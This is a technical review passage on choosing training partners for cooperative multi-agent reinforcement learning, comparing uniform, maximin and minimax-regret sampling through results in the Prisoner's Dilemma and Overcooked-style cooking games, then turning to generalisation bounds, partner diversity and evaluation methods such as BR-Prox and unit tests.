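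Beukman and colleagues review several other estimates of regret from environment design. PAIRED trains a second agent alongside the first and estimates regret as the difference between their returns. Wang and colleagues point out that the second agent need not start as an exact best response. If it is trained to increase the regret, it can only do this by increasing its own return, which moves it towards the best response. A single second agent could serve for a whole population of partners, but it would need information about which partner it had. Otherwise it would face the same conflict between E and H as the first agent.

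Two estimates of regret take less compute because they need no second agent. Maximum Monte Carlo estimates the optimal return as the highest return the agent has achieved in an environment. Positive value loss averages the agent's prediction errors at the steps where it did better than it predicted. Luck can make both estimates positive even when the agent has no room to improve. Suppose that with one partner the return is 10 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The best possible expected return is 5, so the regret is zero. After one game with a return of 10, Maximum Monte Carlo would put the optimal return at 10 and the regret at 5. Both estimates also stay at zero for an agent that has never received a reward and does not expect one.

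*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes a substitute for regret called learnability. If every episode ends in success or failure and the agent succeeds with probability p, the learnability is p(1 − p). It is zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds, and highest at p = 0.5. Learnability can be computed without a best response, but it does not solve the problem of conflicting conventions. In the two-partner game, the agent succeeds with probability x with E and 1 − x with H, so both partners always have the same learnability, x(1 − x). Sampling partners by learnability would therefore be uniform, and the agent would again learn to always play A.

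### Regret stagnation

Minimax regret works best when one policy can do well everywhere. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states that, in environment design, minimax regret guarantees that the agent can solve every solvable environment if the rewards meet certain conditions and training reaches an equilibrium. Such a policy may not exist when partners follow conflicting conventions. In Wang and colleagues' game with two objects, where the agent takes the first object with probability y, its regrets with the two teammates are y and 1 − y, so at least one is always 1/2 or more.

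Beukman and colleagues show that such irreducible regret can stop the agent from improving elsewhere, a problem they call regret stagnation. Suppose a third partner, S, joins E and H in the one-round game. S wears a badge, so the agent recognises it before choosing. S always plays A, and matching it gives a return of 2. The agent could learn to match S every time without changing how it plays with E and H. But its regret with S is at most 2, while its largest regret with E and H is at least 2.86. Minimax regret therefore rates an agent that never matches S as highly as one that always does. At the solution the prior puts no weight on S, so the agent gets no practice with it.

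Drawing a random partner 5% of the time, as Villin and colleagues do, would reduce the problem. S would get at least 1.7% of the episodes, compared with a third under uniform sampling, so learning would be slow but would not stop.

Beukman and colleagues demonstrated stagnation with a game of 64 levers, one of which is correct. In some rounds the agent can see which lever is correct, and it gains 1 point for the right choice and loses 1 for a wrong one. In the other rounds the answer is hidden and both amounts are ten times as large. An agent that guesses at random in the hidden rounds has a regret of about 19.7, which it cannot reduce, while its regret in the visible rounds is never more than 2. The regret-trained agent practised almost only on hidden rounds and did not learn to pull the correct lever even when it could see which one it was.

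The same pattern appeared with simulated robots, which had to either walk or guess an action at random for a very large reward or penalty. On the walking task, an ant-shaped robot scored about the same after regret-based training (−50) as after training on the lowest raw return (−49).

Their remedy refines the solution in stages:

1. Find a minimax regret policy and note which environments the adversary uses.
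2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in those environments.
3. Remove those environments, and minimise the largest regret over the rest by changing only the behaviour that is still free.
4. Repeat until the adversary has used every environment.

With E, H and S, the first round fixes x = 5/7 for partners without a badge. The adversary can then choose only S, and the agent learns to play A when it sees the badge. Regret with S falls to zero, while worst-case regret over the whole population stays at 2.86. Beukman and colleagues' practical version, ReMiDi, pulled the correct lever whenever it was visible. Its ant-shaped robot scored 257.

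Recalculating the minimax regret policy after every observation can destroy the original guarantee. Beukman and colleagues give an example in which an agent sees a signal that identifies its environment correctly 99% of the time, then bets $100 on which of two environments it is in. If it always follows the signal, it wins $98 on average, $2 less than the maximum. If it recalculates after seeing the signal, it prepares for the worst of both environments and ignores how likely each one now is, so it bets at random and its regret rises to $100. An agent that identifies its partner from the partner's first move could make the same mistake.

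ReMiDi is harder to apply to partners than to mazes. It has to determine whether the agent's current situation could also have arisen in an environment from an earlier stage. Beukman and colleagues could calculate this exactly because their environments were deterministic. But a partner who sometimes acts at random can produce almost any sequence of moves, so almost any situation could have arisen earlier, and ReMiDi would leave very little of the agent's behaviour free to change. Beukman and colleagues suggest learning a model of how likely each situation is and treating very unlikely ones as new.

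It is unclear how often regret stagnation would occur with ordinary partners. Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to produce it, and they report that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They say this is partly because a single policy could often do well in every environment, and partly because the usual estimates of regret are inaccurate, which makes irreducible regret less of a problem. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common.

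## Experiments that compare the objectives on the same partners

To compare objectives fairly, researchers must train agents with the same partners and change only the objective or the sampling rule. Villin and colleagues did this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in a cooking game. In both, the maximin agents had the highest worst return with the training partners. In the cooking game they also had the highest average return, even though uniform sampling is meant to maximise it. Part of their advantage therefore probably came from faster or better learning. Zhao and colleagues had earlier compared prioritised with uniform sampling, but they did not measure the worst return.

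### Removing prioritised sampling from MEP

Zhao and colleagues tested their prioritised sampling by training one version of the agent with β = 3 and another with β = 0, which makes the sampling uniform. They used all five Overcooked layouts and five random seeds. The test partner was a human proxy, a network trained to imitate recorded human play. Scores were lower with uniform sampling, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the best performance requires both prioritised sampling and their diversity bonus. They published the scores only as a bar chart, without exact values.

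The ablation scored the agent by its average reward with one partner who was not in the training population. It therefore does not show whether prioritised sampling raised the agent's lowest return with its training partners.

The sampling rule may also have helped by giving the agent more practice with unskilled partners. If the beginner checkpoints have the lowest returns, they get 79% of the practice at β = 3, compared with a third under uniform sampling. A model that imitates people probably makes mistakes too, and Strouse and colleagues found that adding weaker checkpoints more than doubled their agent's score when paired with such a model. Sampling uniformly from a population with extra beginner checkpoints could test this. If that worked as well as β = 3, the probabilities would not need to depend on the agent's returns.

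Zhao and colleagues also tested MEP with people they recruited online. MEP scored higher than the other methods and about as high as pairs of people, but the experiment did not include a version of MEP with uniform sampling. It did include Fictitious Co-Play, which samples uniformly but also uses a different population from MEP.

Rankings of whole methods can also change between studies. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, trained agents with Fictitious Co-Play and MEP and paired each agent with others trained separately by the same method. Fictitious Co-Play agents averaged 107 points in Counter Circuit and 140 in Forced Coordination, while MEP agents averaged 83 and 43.

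### A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 4 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0.

Villin and colleagues had each agent play three rounds with every partner and remember all the earlier moves. One of the nine training partners always cooperates, one always defects and one plays at random. The other six react to the agent. For example, tit-for-tat copies the agent's previous move. Each agent also played with a copy of itself. The game is small enough that Villin and colleagues could calculate returns and gradients exactly instead of estimating them from sampled games.

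The test used 512 new partners, each made by randomly altering a training partner. In any situation, a new partner's probability of cooperating differed from the original's by less than 0.25.

| Agent | Training: average return | Training: worst return | Training: largest regret | Test: average return | Test: worst return | Test: largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
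| Maximin | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Random play | 7.40 | 1.50 | 5.50 | 7.47 | 2.18 | 5.20 |

With the training partners, each agent came first on the measure its own objective targets. On each of the three measures, the objectives ranked in the same order as in the two-partner game.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with uniform sampling, maximin raised the worst return by 1 point and lowered the average by 0.85. Minimax regret raised the worst return by 0.26 and lowered the average by 0.31.

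The agent trained with uniform sampling learned, roughly, to cooperate until its partner defects. With the partner who always defects, it loses the first round and earns 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 points. The maximin agent avoids this loss by defecting from the start, but this lowers its score with other partners. With a tit-for-tat partner that opens by cooperating, an agent that always defects earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points, while cooperating twice and then defecting would earn 4 + 4 + 5 = 13.

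Because training concentrated on the partner who always defects, the maximin agent never learned to respond to cooperation. Villin and colleagues suggest that another policy could match its worst return with a lower largest regret and better overall performance, but the payoffs rule out the lower regret. To earn 3 points with the partner who always defects, an agent has to defect in the first round and keep defecting as long as its partner does. Two copies of such an agent will defect in every round and earn 3 points each, while two copies of an agent that always cooperates would earn 12 each. Any agent with a worst return of 3 therefore has a regret of 9 with its own copy, and could improve only on the maximin agent's average return.

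With the test partners, the maximin agent had the highest average return as well as the highest worst return. Villin and colleagues' definition of the average may explain much of this. The agent's 3 points with its own copy have a weight of 1/10 in the training average but only 1/513 in the test average. Without the copy, its training average rises from 7.69 to 8.21. The agent trained with uniform sampling earns 9 to 12 points with its own copy if it cooperates at least until the last round. Leaving out both copies would then shrink the uniform-sampling agent's lead in training from 0.85 to less than 0.3, and the changes to the partners would only have to reverse this smaller lead.

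In a single further run, Villin and colleagues varied how much the test partners differed from the training partners. As the difference grew, performance dropped most for the agent trained with uniform sampling. The maximin agent's worst return stayed at 3 because its worst case was always being partnered with a copy of itself.

Since the Prisoner's Dilemma is not purely cooperative, the partner who always defects can hold the agent to 3 points by playing selfishly. In a game with shared rewards, a partner who limited every agent to a low return would also get a low return itself, so it would have to be incompetent. This experiment confirms that the algorithm can find the solutions the theory predicts, but it gives little information about how much average return an agent loses under maximin when both players want the same outcome.

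### Collaborative Cooking

The second experiment used Collaborative Cooking, a version of the cooperative game Overcooked. It comes from Melting Pot, a collection of games for testing agents with unfamiliar players. Two cooks make tomato soup, and both earn 20 points for every soup that either delivers. Each cook sees only the part of the kitchen around it, and the agents use recurrent networks to remember earlier observations.

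Villin and colleagues trained ten partners in small groups. They varied how much weight each partner gave to the other player's rewards and how averse it was to negative rewards. To encourage different habits, they gave each partner delivery points only for soups it delivered.

All the agents then trained with the same ten partners and with copies of themselves for up to 40 million steps. Villin and colleagues used two layouts, Circuit and Cramped, and three random seeds. They tested the agents with ten new partners from a second run of the same procedure and with partners from Melting Pot. The table combines the results from both layouts and gives standard errors over the three seeds.

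| Partners | Agent | Average return | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Uniform sampling | 209.7 ± 23.9 | 96.8 ± 13.4 | 357.6 ± 16.1 |
| Training | Maximin | 266.9 ± 4.3 | 225.3 ± 11.5 | 266.0 ± 7.9 |
| Training | Minimax regret | 232.0 ± 18.6 | 144.3 ± 14.4 | 230.7 ± 28.2 |
| New | Uniform sampling | 151.4 ± 19.5 | 33.6 ± 5.9 | 327.1 ± 14.0 |
| New | Maximin | 195.7 ± 6.2 | 66.0 ± 6.8 | 266.4 ± 10.1 |
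| New | Minimax regret | 172.2 ± 15.4 | 65.1 ± 16.0 | 248.2 ± 28.4 |
| Melting Pot | Uniform sampling | 171.8 ± 21.1 | 106.3 ± 9.3 | 228.1 ± 5.8 |
| Melting Pot | Maximin | 273.8 ± 4.9 | 224.9 ± 7.1 | 118.0 ± 7.1 |
| Melting Pot | Minimax regret | 206.8 ± 12.6 | 148.7 ± 9.1 | 187.1 ± 13.0 |

With their worst training partner, the maximin agents earned 225.3 points, or about 11 soups, and the agents trained with uniform sampling earned 96.8, or about 5 soups. The difference is about seven standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Self-play agents, which trained without the ten partners, had a worst return of 15.7. Adding the partners with uniform sampling raised this by 81 points, less than the further 128 points gained by switching from uniform sampling to maximin.

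Even so, the maximin agents were far from the best response to some partners. Their largest regret with the training partners was 266. An agent that acted at random had a largest regret of 505.4, so the best response to at least one partner must have earned more than 500 points.

The results for minimax regret are less clear. The minimax-regret agents had the lowest maximum regret with the training partners, but the maximin agents' was only 35 points higher, and the standard error for the minimax-regret agents alone is 28. With the Melting Pot partners, the maximin agents had a much lower maximum regret than the minimax-regret agents. This may be partly because the best responses were inexact.

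The standard errors reflect only the variation between training runs, because Villin and colleagues used the same ten training partners for every seed. The size of the differences between the objectives could change with another population.

### Why the maximin agents also had a higher average

The maximin agents averaged 57 points more with the training partners than the agents trained with uniform sampling. Uniform sampling is meant to maximise this average, so if the difference is real, training fell at least 57 points short of the best possible average. Uniform sampling did produce the highest average in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Villin and colleagues could calculate the gradients exactly.

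The averages differ by only about 2.4 standard errors, which could be chance with three runs per method. But the learning curves also show that uniform sampling had not reached its optimum. On the Circuit layout, the worst return under uniform sampling, averaged over the three runs, stayed close to zero. Returns in this game cannot be negative, so every run must have failed almost completely with at least one partner.

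That failure alone cannot explain the difference. Each average covers the agent's scores with ten partners and a copy of itself on two layouts, or 22 pairings if all count equally. Failing with one partner on one layout would lower the average by about 12 points if the agent would otherwise have scored a typical 267. The agents trained with uniform sampling must have done worse with several other partners too.

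Villin and colleagues suggest that changing the prior during training works like curriculum learning, in which the order of the tasks makes them easier to learn. They think it leads the agent to explore different behaviours and makes learning smoother. The maximin and regret agents also seemed to learn faster.

Maximin can speed up learning even when it leads to the same final policy as the average objective. Suppose an agent can recognise each of ten partners and can earn up to 10 points with each. Nine of them require one right choice, and the tenth requires ten in a row. At first the agent chooses correctly half the time, so it earns an average of 5 points with each of the nine and about 0.01 with the tenth. For each partner, the probability of a right choice grows at a rate equal to the slope of the return multiplied by that partner's weight in the objective.

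Maximin starts with all the weight on the tenth partner, then divides it among the partners so that all ten returns rise together. The agent earns 10 points with every partner after 0.77 units of training time. By then, an agent trained with uniform sampling has mastered the nine easy partners but still earns about 0.01 with the tenth, so its average is about 9. If both runs stopped after one unit, maximin would therefore have the higher average. The agent trained with uniform sampling needs 3.19 units to master the tenth partner, about four times as long as maximin needs for all ten.

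In a kitchen, practice with a hard partner may also teach the agent skills it can use with others. For example, if a partner never fetches plates, the agent has to learn to fetch them itself. This could explain why the maximin agents did better with several partners, not only the hardest.

Four further experiments would help separate these explanations:

- Train an agent with uniform sampling for much longer. If its average catches up with the maximin agents', uniform sampling was only slower. If its average levels off below theirs, the agent is probably stuck in a local optimum.
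- Continue training a finished maximin agent with uniform sampling. If its average rises and its worst return falls, the two objectives conflict. If both stay the same, the original difference probably came from learning.
- Train an agent with fixed weights equal to the average weights from a maximin run. If it does as well as the maximin agent, extra practice with hard partners is enough, and the order does not matter.
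- Choose partners as in maximin training but scale down the updates from frequently chosen partners, as in experience replay, so that the objective is still the average return. If the agent still does better than with uniform sampling, the benefit comes from the choice of practice episodes and not from the maximin objective.

Villin and colleagues do not report any of these experiments. They do propose developing their method into a curriculum over partners.

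### Other tests of uneven sampling

Later experiments with uneven sampling have had mixed results, and many also change the partners or something else. For example, Wang and colleagues compare methods that generate new partners during training. Different objectives then produce different partners, so the results do not isolate the effect of the objective.

Kang and colleagues got better results by using the most impaired partners less often. They create partners by penalising them for entering a certain state of the game, such as the one in which a cook picks up a plate. Each partner then has to find another way to do the task. If the state is essential, the partner may hardly be able to do the task at all. To avoid too many such partners, they choose the blocked state s with a probability proportional to

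e^(−βΔV(s)),

where ΔV(s) is the estimated loss of return from blocking s. They raise β from 0 to 1 during training, so the choice starts out uniform and then shifts towards less harmful states.

On Counter Circuit, agents from separate training runs averaged 168.0 points with each other under this rule and 119.2 when the researchers chose the states uniformly. The rule resembles a soft-min with the sign reversed, because it favours partners who can still earn a high return. The result is compatible with those for maximin because Kang and colleagues measure the harm that blocking a state does to partners playing with copies of themselves, whereas maximin uses partners' returns with the agent in training. A competent partner with an unfamiliar convention would be hard for the agent to play with but would not count as impaired under their rule. Their experiment also changes which partners exist,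 so it does not test sampling from a fixed population.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) reports a gain from uneven sampling in a related problem, where teams of drones collect data and may lose members. Training more often with small teams raised the success rate by an average of 3 percentage points over uniform sampling. It gave the highest or joint-highest rate at every team size, even though larger teams got a smaller share of the training episodes. The maximin cooks similarly did better on average. Sampling team sizes uniformly and changing only how the algorithm drew on its stored experience also helped, but less.

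*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) compares return and regret as measures for choosing Overcooked layouts during training. Agents trained on layouts chosen by return did better with a human proxy on all five test layouts than agents trained on layouts chosen by regret. This agrees with Villin and colleagues' cooking results, although it concerns the choice of layouts rather than partners.

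Another option is to choose partners from whom the agent can currently learn the most. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, create partners by mixing the agent's own policy with biased random behaviour. They favour partners with whom the agent's results vary more, using this variation as a measure of learnability. Unlike maximin, this rule gives little weight to a partner with whom the agent always fails.

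Some researchers keep uniform sampling to make comparisons between methods fairer. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) accepts that prioritised sampling can make agents more robust, but argues that it requires choosing which partners to emphasise and could add prior knowledge to the comparison. Uniform sampling still emphasises some conventions over others, because the agent gets more practice with conventions that more partners in the population share.

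## From the training population to unseen partners

Maximin training protects an agent against its worst training partner, but most agents will work with partners they have never met. In Villin and colleagues' cooking game, the maximin agents' worst return was less than a third as high with new partners as with the training partners, and their lead over uniform sampling on this measure shrank from 128.5 points to 32.4. The new partners may also have been harder to work with, because an agent acting at random averaged 32.2 points with them and 42.8 with the training partners. With the unfamiliar Melting Pot partners, however, the maximin agents' worst return was almost the same as in training.

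### When the guarantee carries over

Suppose a stranger in the two-partner game plays A with probability q, and matches pay the same as before. The agent's return is then

10xq + 4(1 − x)(1 − q) = qJ_E + (1 − q)J_H.

This is a weighted average of the two training returns, so it cannot be lower than the smaller of them. The maximin agent earns 20/7 with every such stranger, as it does with any mix of E and H. In longer games, the guarantee also covers a stranger who picks one training partner at random before each episode and copies it throughout, but it can fail if the stranger switches from copying one partner to copying another mid-episode.

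Suppose the game has a third action, D, which yields a return of 4 if both players choose it. Neither E nor H ever plays D, so an agent trained with them learns never to play it, whichever objective it maximises. With a stranger who always plays D, the agent's return is zero, which could not have been predicted from its training returns. Any guarantee about strangers therefore requires the assumption that they resemble the training partners in some way.

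### Two bounds for similar strangers

Zhao and colleagues call a stranger's policy p′ ε-close to a training partner's policy p if, for every action a in every state s,

|p′(a|s) / p(a|s) − 1| < ε.

With ε = 0.01, an action that the training partner takes 50% of the time must have a probability between 49.5% and 50.5% for the stranger. If C is the agent's worst return in the population, its return with the stranger is more than

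C(1 − ε)^T,

where T is the number of steps. The proof compares the probabilities of whole episodes. An episode contains T of the partner's actions, and each is at least 1 − ε times as likely with the stranger, so the episode is at least (1 − ε)^T times as likely. As long as no episode has a negative total reward, the expected return shrinks by no more than this factor.

Villin and colleagues use differences instead of ratios. With one partner, their distance is the sum of |p′(a|s) − p(a|s)| over all actions, in the state where this sum is largest. If every stranger is within ε of some training partner, the maximin agent's worst return with strangers is more than

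C − εT²r_max / 2,

where r_max is the largest reward in a single step. One factor of T appears because the stranger can act differently at any step, and the other because a different action can affect the rewards at all later steps. (The proof drops a small term. The correct factor is T(T + 1) instead of T², which makes little difference in long games.)

The same ε is a stricter condition in the first bound than in the second. Any stranger who is ε-close by the first definition is also within ε by the second, but the reverse can fail. Suppose a training partner plays A 99% of the time and B 1%, and a stranger plays A 95% and B 5%. The differences add up to 0.08. But the stranger plays B five times as often, so the ratio differs from 1 by 4, and the first bound gives no guarantee. If the training partner never plays B, as with E, the ratio is undefined.

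Both bounds are very weak over the 400 steps of a standard Overcooked episode, where a soup pays 20 points.

| ε | Share of C that the first bound guarantees | Loss that the second bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.8% | 16,000 points |
| 0.001 | 67% | 1,600 points |
| 0.0001 | 96% | 160 points |

If the agent earns 200 points with its worst training partner, the first bound guarantees 3.6 points at ε = 0.01. The second guarantees nothing, since even a pair that served a soup at every step would earn only 8,000 points. Yet an unseen partner this close to a training partner would act differently at most 0.5% of the time, or about twice per episode.

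The bounds are weak because they assume that whenever a test partner acts differently from a training partner, the difference does as much damage as possible. In a kitchen, a cook who takes one wrong step usually loses only a moment. In Villin and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, the test partners were within ε = 0.5 of the training partners, so over three rounds with a largest reward of 5, the bound allows a loss of 11.25 points. The maximin agent had only 3 points to lose, and its worst return did not fall.

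Villin and colleagues also prove a version for regret, which allows twice the loss because the best response's return can change too. They point out that no better guarantee is possible for the average return with unseen partners, because those partners might all resemble the worst training partner.

Even bounds that are too weak to use show what a developer gains and loses by enlarging the population. Adding a partner can never raise the highest achievable C, and lowers it if the agent cannot do as well with the new partner. But it can bring the population closer to unseen partners that no existing partner resembles.

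### Adding diversity with population entropy

Developers usually try to cover more strangers by making the training partners differ from one another. MEP does this with a bonus for population entropy. At each state, Zhao and colleagues average the action probabilities of all n partners to get a mean policy p̄, and calculate its entropy:

−[p̄(a₁|s) log p̄(a₁|s) + p̄(a₂|s) log p̄(a₂|s) + …].

The entropy is highest when the mean policy p̄ gives every action the same probability. During training, each partner plays with a copy of itself and earns the game's reward plus −α log p̄(a|s) for the action it takes. This bonus is larger for actions that few partners choose, and α scales it.

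Population entropy comes from disagreement between partners and randomness within each one. For E and H, the mean policy plays A half the time, so the entropy is log 2, and all of it comes from disagreement. Two partners who each toss a coin have the same population entropy, but they are identical, so they would give the agent no practice in adapting to different conventions.

The bonus can produce a lot of randomness if α is too large. In Counter Circuit, Zhao and colleagues measured the mean policy's entropy as 0.988 without the bonus and 1.791 at α = 0.05. The second value is almost the maximum for Overcooked's six actions, log 6 or about 1.792, so the mean policy was almost uniformly random. Five partners who each always chose a different action could reach only log 5, about 1.609, so at least some partners must have been acting randomly themselves. Zhao and colleagues used α = 0.01 on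 most layouts.

### Partners described by language models

*PopGen*, published in October 2026, takes a different approach. Two cooks can move differently while doing the same job, so differences in their actions may not matter to the agent. The researchers therefore describe partners in words and turn each description into a program:

1. A language model writes about twice as many descriptions of behaviour as needed, then merges them into the best set.
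2. The model writes a Python program for each description.
3. A model that can interpret images watches the program play and judges in what share of episodes it follows the description.
4. Another model explains what went wrong, and the first one rewrites the program. After up to five attempts, the researchers keep the best version.

The final programs still do not always behave as described. In Overcooked, they followed their descriptions in 63% of episodes from new starting positions.

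Populations from self-play often lack this variety. In one of the paper's games, two agents have to meet at one of four landmarks. Groups of four self-play agents covered an average of 2.8 landmarks, and in one group all four agents chose the same one. In Overcooked, the self-play agents mostly fetched onions and filled pots. For each of the 20 agents, serving made up 0% of the recorded task actions, rounded to the nearest percent. This kitchen also gives points for intermediate tasks, so agents could score without delivering soup.

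This explains why the self-play-trained agent from the first section, with returns of (5.55, 0, 0, 0), never put an onion in the pot. Its training partners already did that. Giving more weight to the hardest partners would not have helped much, because hardly any of them needed the agent to fetch onions.

### The worst-case comparison

*PopGen* compares agents in Overcooked, the landmark game, Level-Based Foraging and Predator-Prey, using four scripted test partners in each game. In Level-Based Foraging, agents collect food that one of them may be too weak to lift alone. In Predator-Prey, they can catch rabbits separately or more valuable stags together. The table shows the mean and standard deviation, over five runs, of each agent's return with its worst test partner. Reward scales differ between games.

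| Training method | Landmark game | Level-Based Foraging | Predator-Prey | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PopGen* population | 1.41 ± 0.89 | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 1.33 ± 0.13 | 31.2 ± 44.6 |
| MEP | 0.62 ± 0.57 | 0.68 ± 0.14 | 0.98 ± 0.09 | 2.3 ± 3.7 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 ± 0.52 | 0.49 ± 0.08 | 0.64 ± 0.21 | 11.2 ± 0.5 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 1.07 ± 0.14 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Self-play population | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.71 ± 0.11 | 1.04 ± 0.14 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

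The comparison with MEP is the most useful one here because both agents used rank-based prioritised sampling at β = 1, the same learning algorithm, the same amount of training and four partners each. One earned 31.2 points in Overcooked and the other 2.3. The sampling rule cannot explain this gap, so the most likely explanation is the difference between their partner populations.

The Overcooked result is uncertain, however. The standard deviation is larger than the mean, so a few good runs probably account for much of the score, and the gap to MEP is only about 1.4 standard errors. The evidence is much stronger in Predator-Prey, where the gap is about five standard errors. In Level-Based Foraging, the methods differ too little to separate most of them.

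The two populations also differed in ways other than diversity:

- The MEP partners were neural networks and the *PopGen* partners were programs. The test partners were programs too, although the researchers wrote them without language models and kept them hidden from the models.
- Some test partners were narrow specialists, such as a cook who only fills the pot. The paper's own example of a generated behaviour is a cook who specialises in putting onions in the pot. The test may therefore favour a population of described specialists over one trained with an entropy bonus.
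- This version of MEP had fewer partners than Zhao and colleagues' original, no weaker checkpoints and a lower β. The original method might have done better.

Training agents on both populations, with uniform and prioritised sampling for each, could show how much the objective adds to the effect of the population.

### More distinct partners

A second experiment in *PopGen* is better evidence for coverage because it varies the number of distinct partners but generates them all by the same method. The researchers trained Overcooked agents with 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 8 distinct partners, generating five separate populations of each size. They filled every pool to eight partners, using copies where necessary, and gave every agent the same amount of training.

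When agents trained with one or two distinct partners, their worst return with the test partners was about zero in every run. With three or more, it was clearly higher, averaging up to 39, even though having more distinct partners meant less practice with each one.

The average return rose by 34% when the researchers added the fourth partner, and then levelled off. The diversity of the descriptions, measured as the average distance between their numerical representations, also levelled off. This suggests that a few partners can cover the main ways of dividing the work in this kitchen. Once the pool contains a partner who fills pots and one who serves, the agent learns little from another pot-filler. Games with more roles or conventions would probably need larger populations.

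### What an average over test partners hides

Even a good set of test partners can fail to reveal neglect if researchers report only the mean. The next table gives the average return with each Overcooked test partner in *PopGen*. Each percentage is the score divided by the highest score that any of the five methods achieved with that partner. This is a rough form of normalised return, and the true percentages may be lower because a best response could earn more than any of the five methods did.

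| Test partner | *PopGen* population | CoMeDi | Self-play population | Fictitious Co-Play | MEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only fills the pot | 36 (100%) | 11 (31%) | 12 (33%) | 12 (33%) | 17 (47%) |
| Fetches a dish and serves | 53 (38%) | 141 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 2 (1%) |
| Fills and starts the pot | 341 (100%) | 81 (24%) | 242 (71%) | 150 (44%) | 113 (33%) |
| Waits for the soup, then serves | 53 (47%) | 112 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 2 (2%) |
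| Mean | 121 (71%) | 86 (64%) | 63 (26%) | 41 (19%) | 34 (21%) |

The agent trained with the self-play population has almost twice the mean return of the MEP agent, but it scores zero with two of the four partners, and most of its mean comes from a single partner. The same partner accounts for 71% of the *PopGen* agent's total. Without that partner, the agent's mean would be 47 points, compared with 88 for CoMeDi.

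The minimum return reveals complete failures but can mislead, because it depends on how many points can be earned with each partner. By raw return, CoMeDi's worst partner is the cook who only fills the pot, with whom no method earned more than 36 points. By percentage, its worst partner is the cook who also starts the pot, with whom CoMeDi earned 81 points and another method earned 341. The second partner is a better guide to what the agent still has to learn.

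The worst average also differs from the average of the worst returns. The *PopGen* agent's lowest average in the table is 36, while its worst-case score is 31.2. The worst-case score uses the worst partner from each run, which was not always the same one. Averaging over runs first can hide a failure that affects only some of the trained agents.

### BR-Prox and the choice of test partners

*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for zero-shot coordination that addresses some of these problems. Its score, BR-Prox, normalises the agent's return with each test partner using an approximate best response, so a partner with whom high returns are possible no longer dominates the result.

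Some ways of combining these ratios can again hide neglect of some partners. Wang and colleagues use an inter-quartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the values, and they advise reporting the spread as well. An inter-quartile mean keeps a few unusual results from distorting the score, but those results may come from the partners the agent fails with. If an agent's ratios with four partners are 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, the inter-quartile mean is 0.8, the ordinary mean is 0.6 and the minimum is 0. With twelve test partners, an agent could fail completely with three of them without affecting the inter-quartile mean.

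Wang and colleagues also criticise the usual test partners. Networks that imitate people vary too little and may not behave like real people. Partners from self-play may resemble the training population. Tests with human players avoid both problems but are expensive and hard to reproduce. Their toolkit generates test partners as follows:

1. Add random bonuses or penalties for certain events to the game's normal reward. Keeping the normal reward discourages the partner from ruining the game.
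2. Train a partner on the combined reward alongside a second agent that earns only the normal reward. The second agent serves as the approximate best response.
3. Describe each best response by how often different events occur when it plays.
4. Select a set of partners whose best responses differ as much as possible, then add earlier checkpoints of some partners.

Selecting partners with different best responses avoids testing the same skill repeatedly. In the two-partner game, the best response to any partner who plays A more than 2/7 of the time is to always play A. A partner who always plays A and one who tosses a coin therefore require the same policy from the agent, even though they behave differently. Partners E and H require different policies.

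Wang and colleagues measure the variety in step 4 with the determinant of a table of similarities between the best responses. The determinant is zero if any two best responses are identical and highest if they all have nothing in common. The method therefore selects a set containing E and H over one containing E and the coin-tosser. It also reduces the influence of common conventions on the average score, because partners who follow the same convention tend to have similar best responses.

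### Unit tests for rare situations

Random samples of test partners will often miss rare failures. If an agent fails with 5% of strangers, a test with four randomly chosen strangers has an 81% chance of missing the failure. With 25 strangers the chance is still 28%, and the test needs 59 to bring the chance below 5%. A large number of users would eventually expose the failure after release.

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, addressed this problem with an idea from software engineering. Programmers write unit tests, which check whether a program gives the right result in one specific situation. Knott and colleagues wrote such tests for Overcooked. In each test, they put the agent in a situation where a person could easily see what it should do, and checked whether it did so within a time limit. They wrote three kinds:

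- State tests check unusual situations in the kitchen. If someone has left a finished soup on the counter, for example, the agent should deliver it.
- Partner tests check unusual behaviour. If the partner insists on delivering a soup and the agent is blocking the way, the agent should move.
- Memory tests require the agent to notice how its partner has behaved over time. If the partner has stopped moving, the agent should take over its tasks.

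Each situation had several versions with slightly different starting positions, because small changes can affect what a trained network does. The researchers also played with trained agents to look for weaknesses they had not thought of.

No agent trained with deep reinforcement learning scored above 65%. A hand-designed planning agent scored 86% on the state tests, 95% on the partner tests and 75% on the memory tests, so most of the tasks were possible. Knott and colleagues also found that test scores were only weakly related to average reward. For example, training from a wider range of kitchen states improved the test scores but lowered the average reward.

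Unit tests avoid the difficulty of estimating best responses because the designers choose situations where success is possible. A failed test then shows that the agent missed something it could have done. But designers can only test situations they think of. Knott and colleagues therefore warn that even a perfect score would not prove an agent robust, and expect developers to keep adding tests as they discover new failures.

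## Generating hard partners during training

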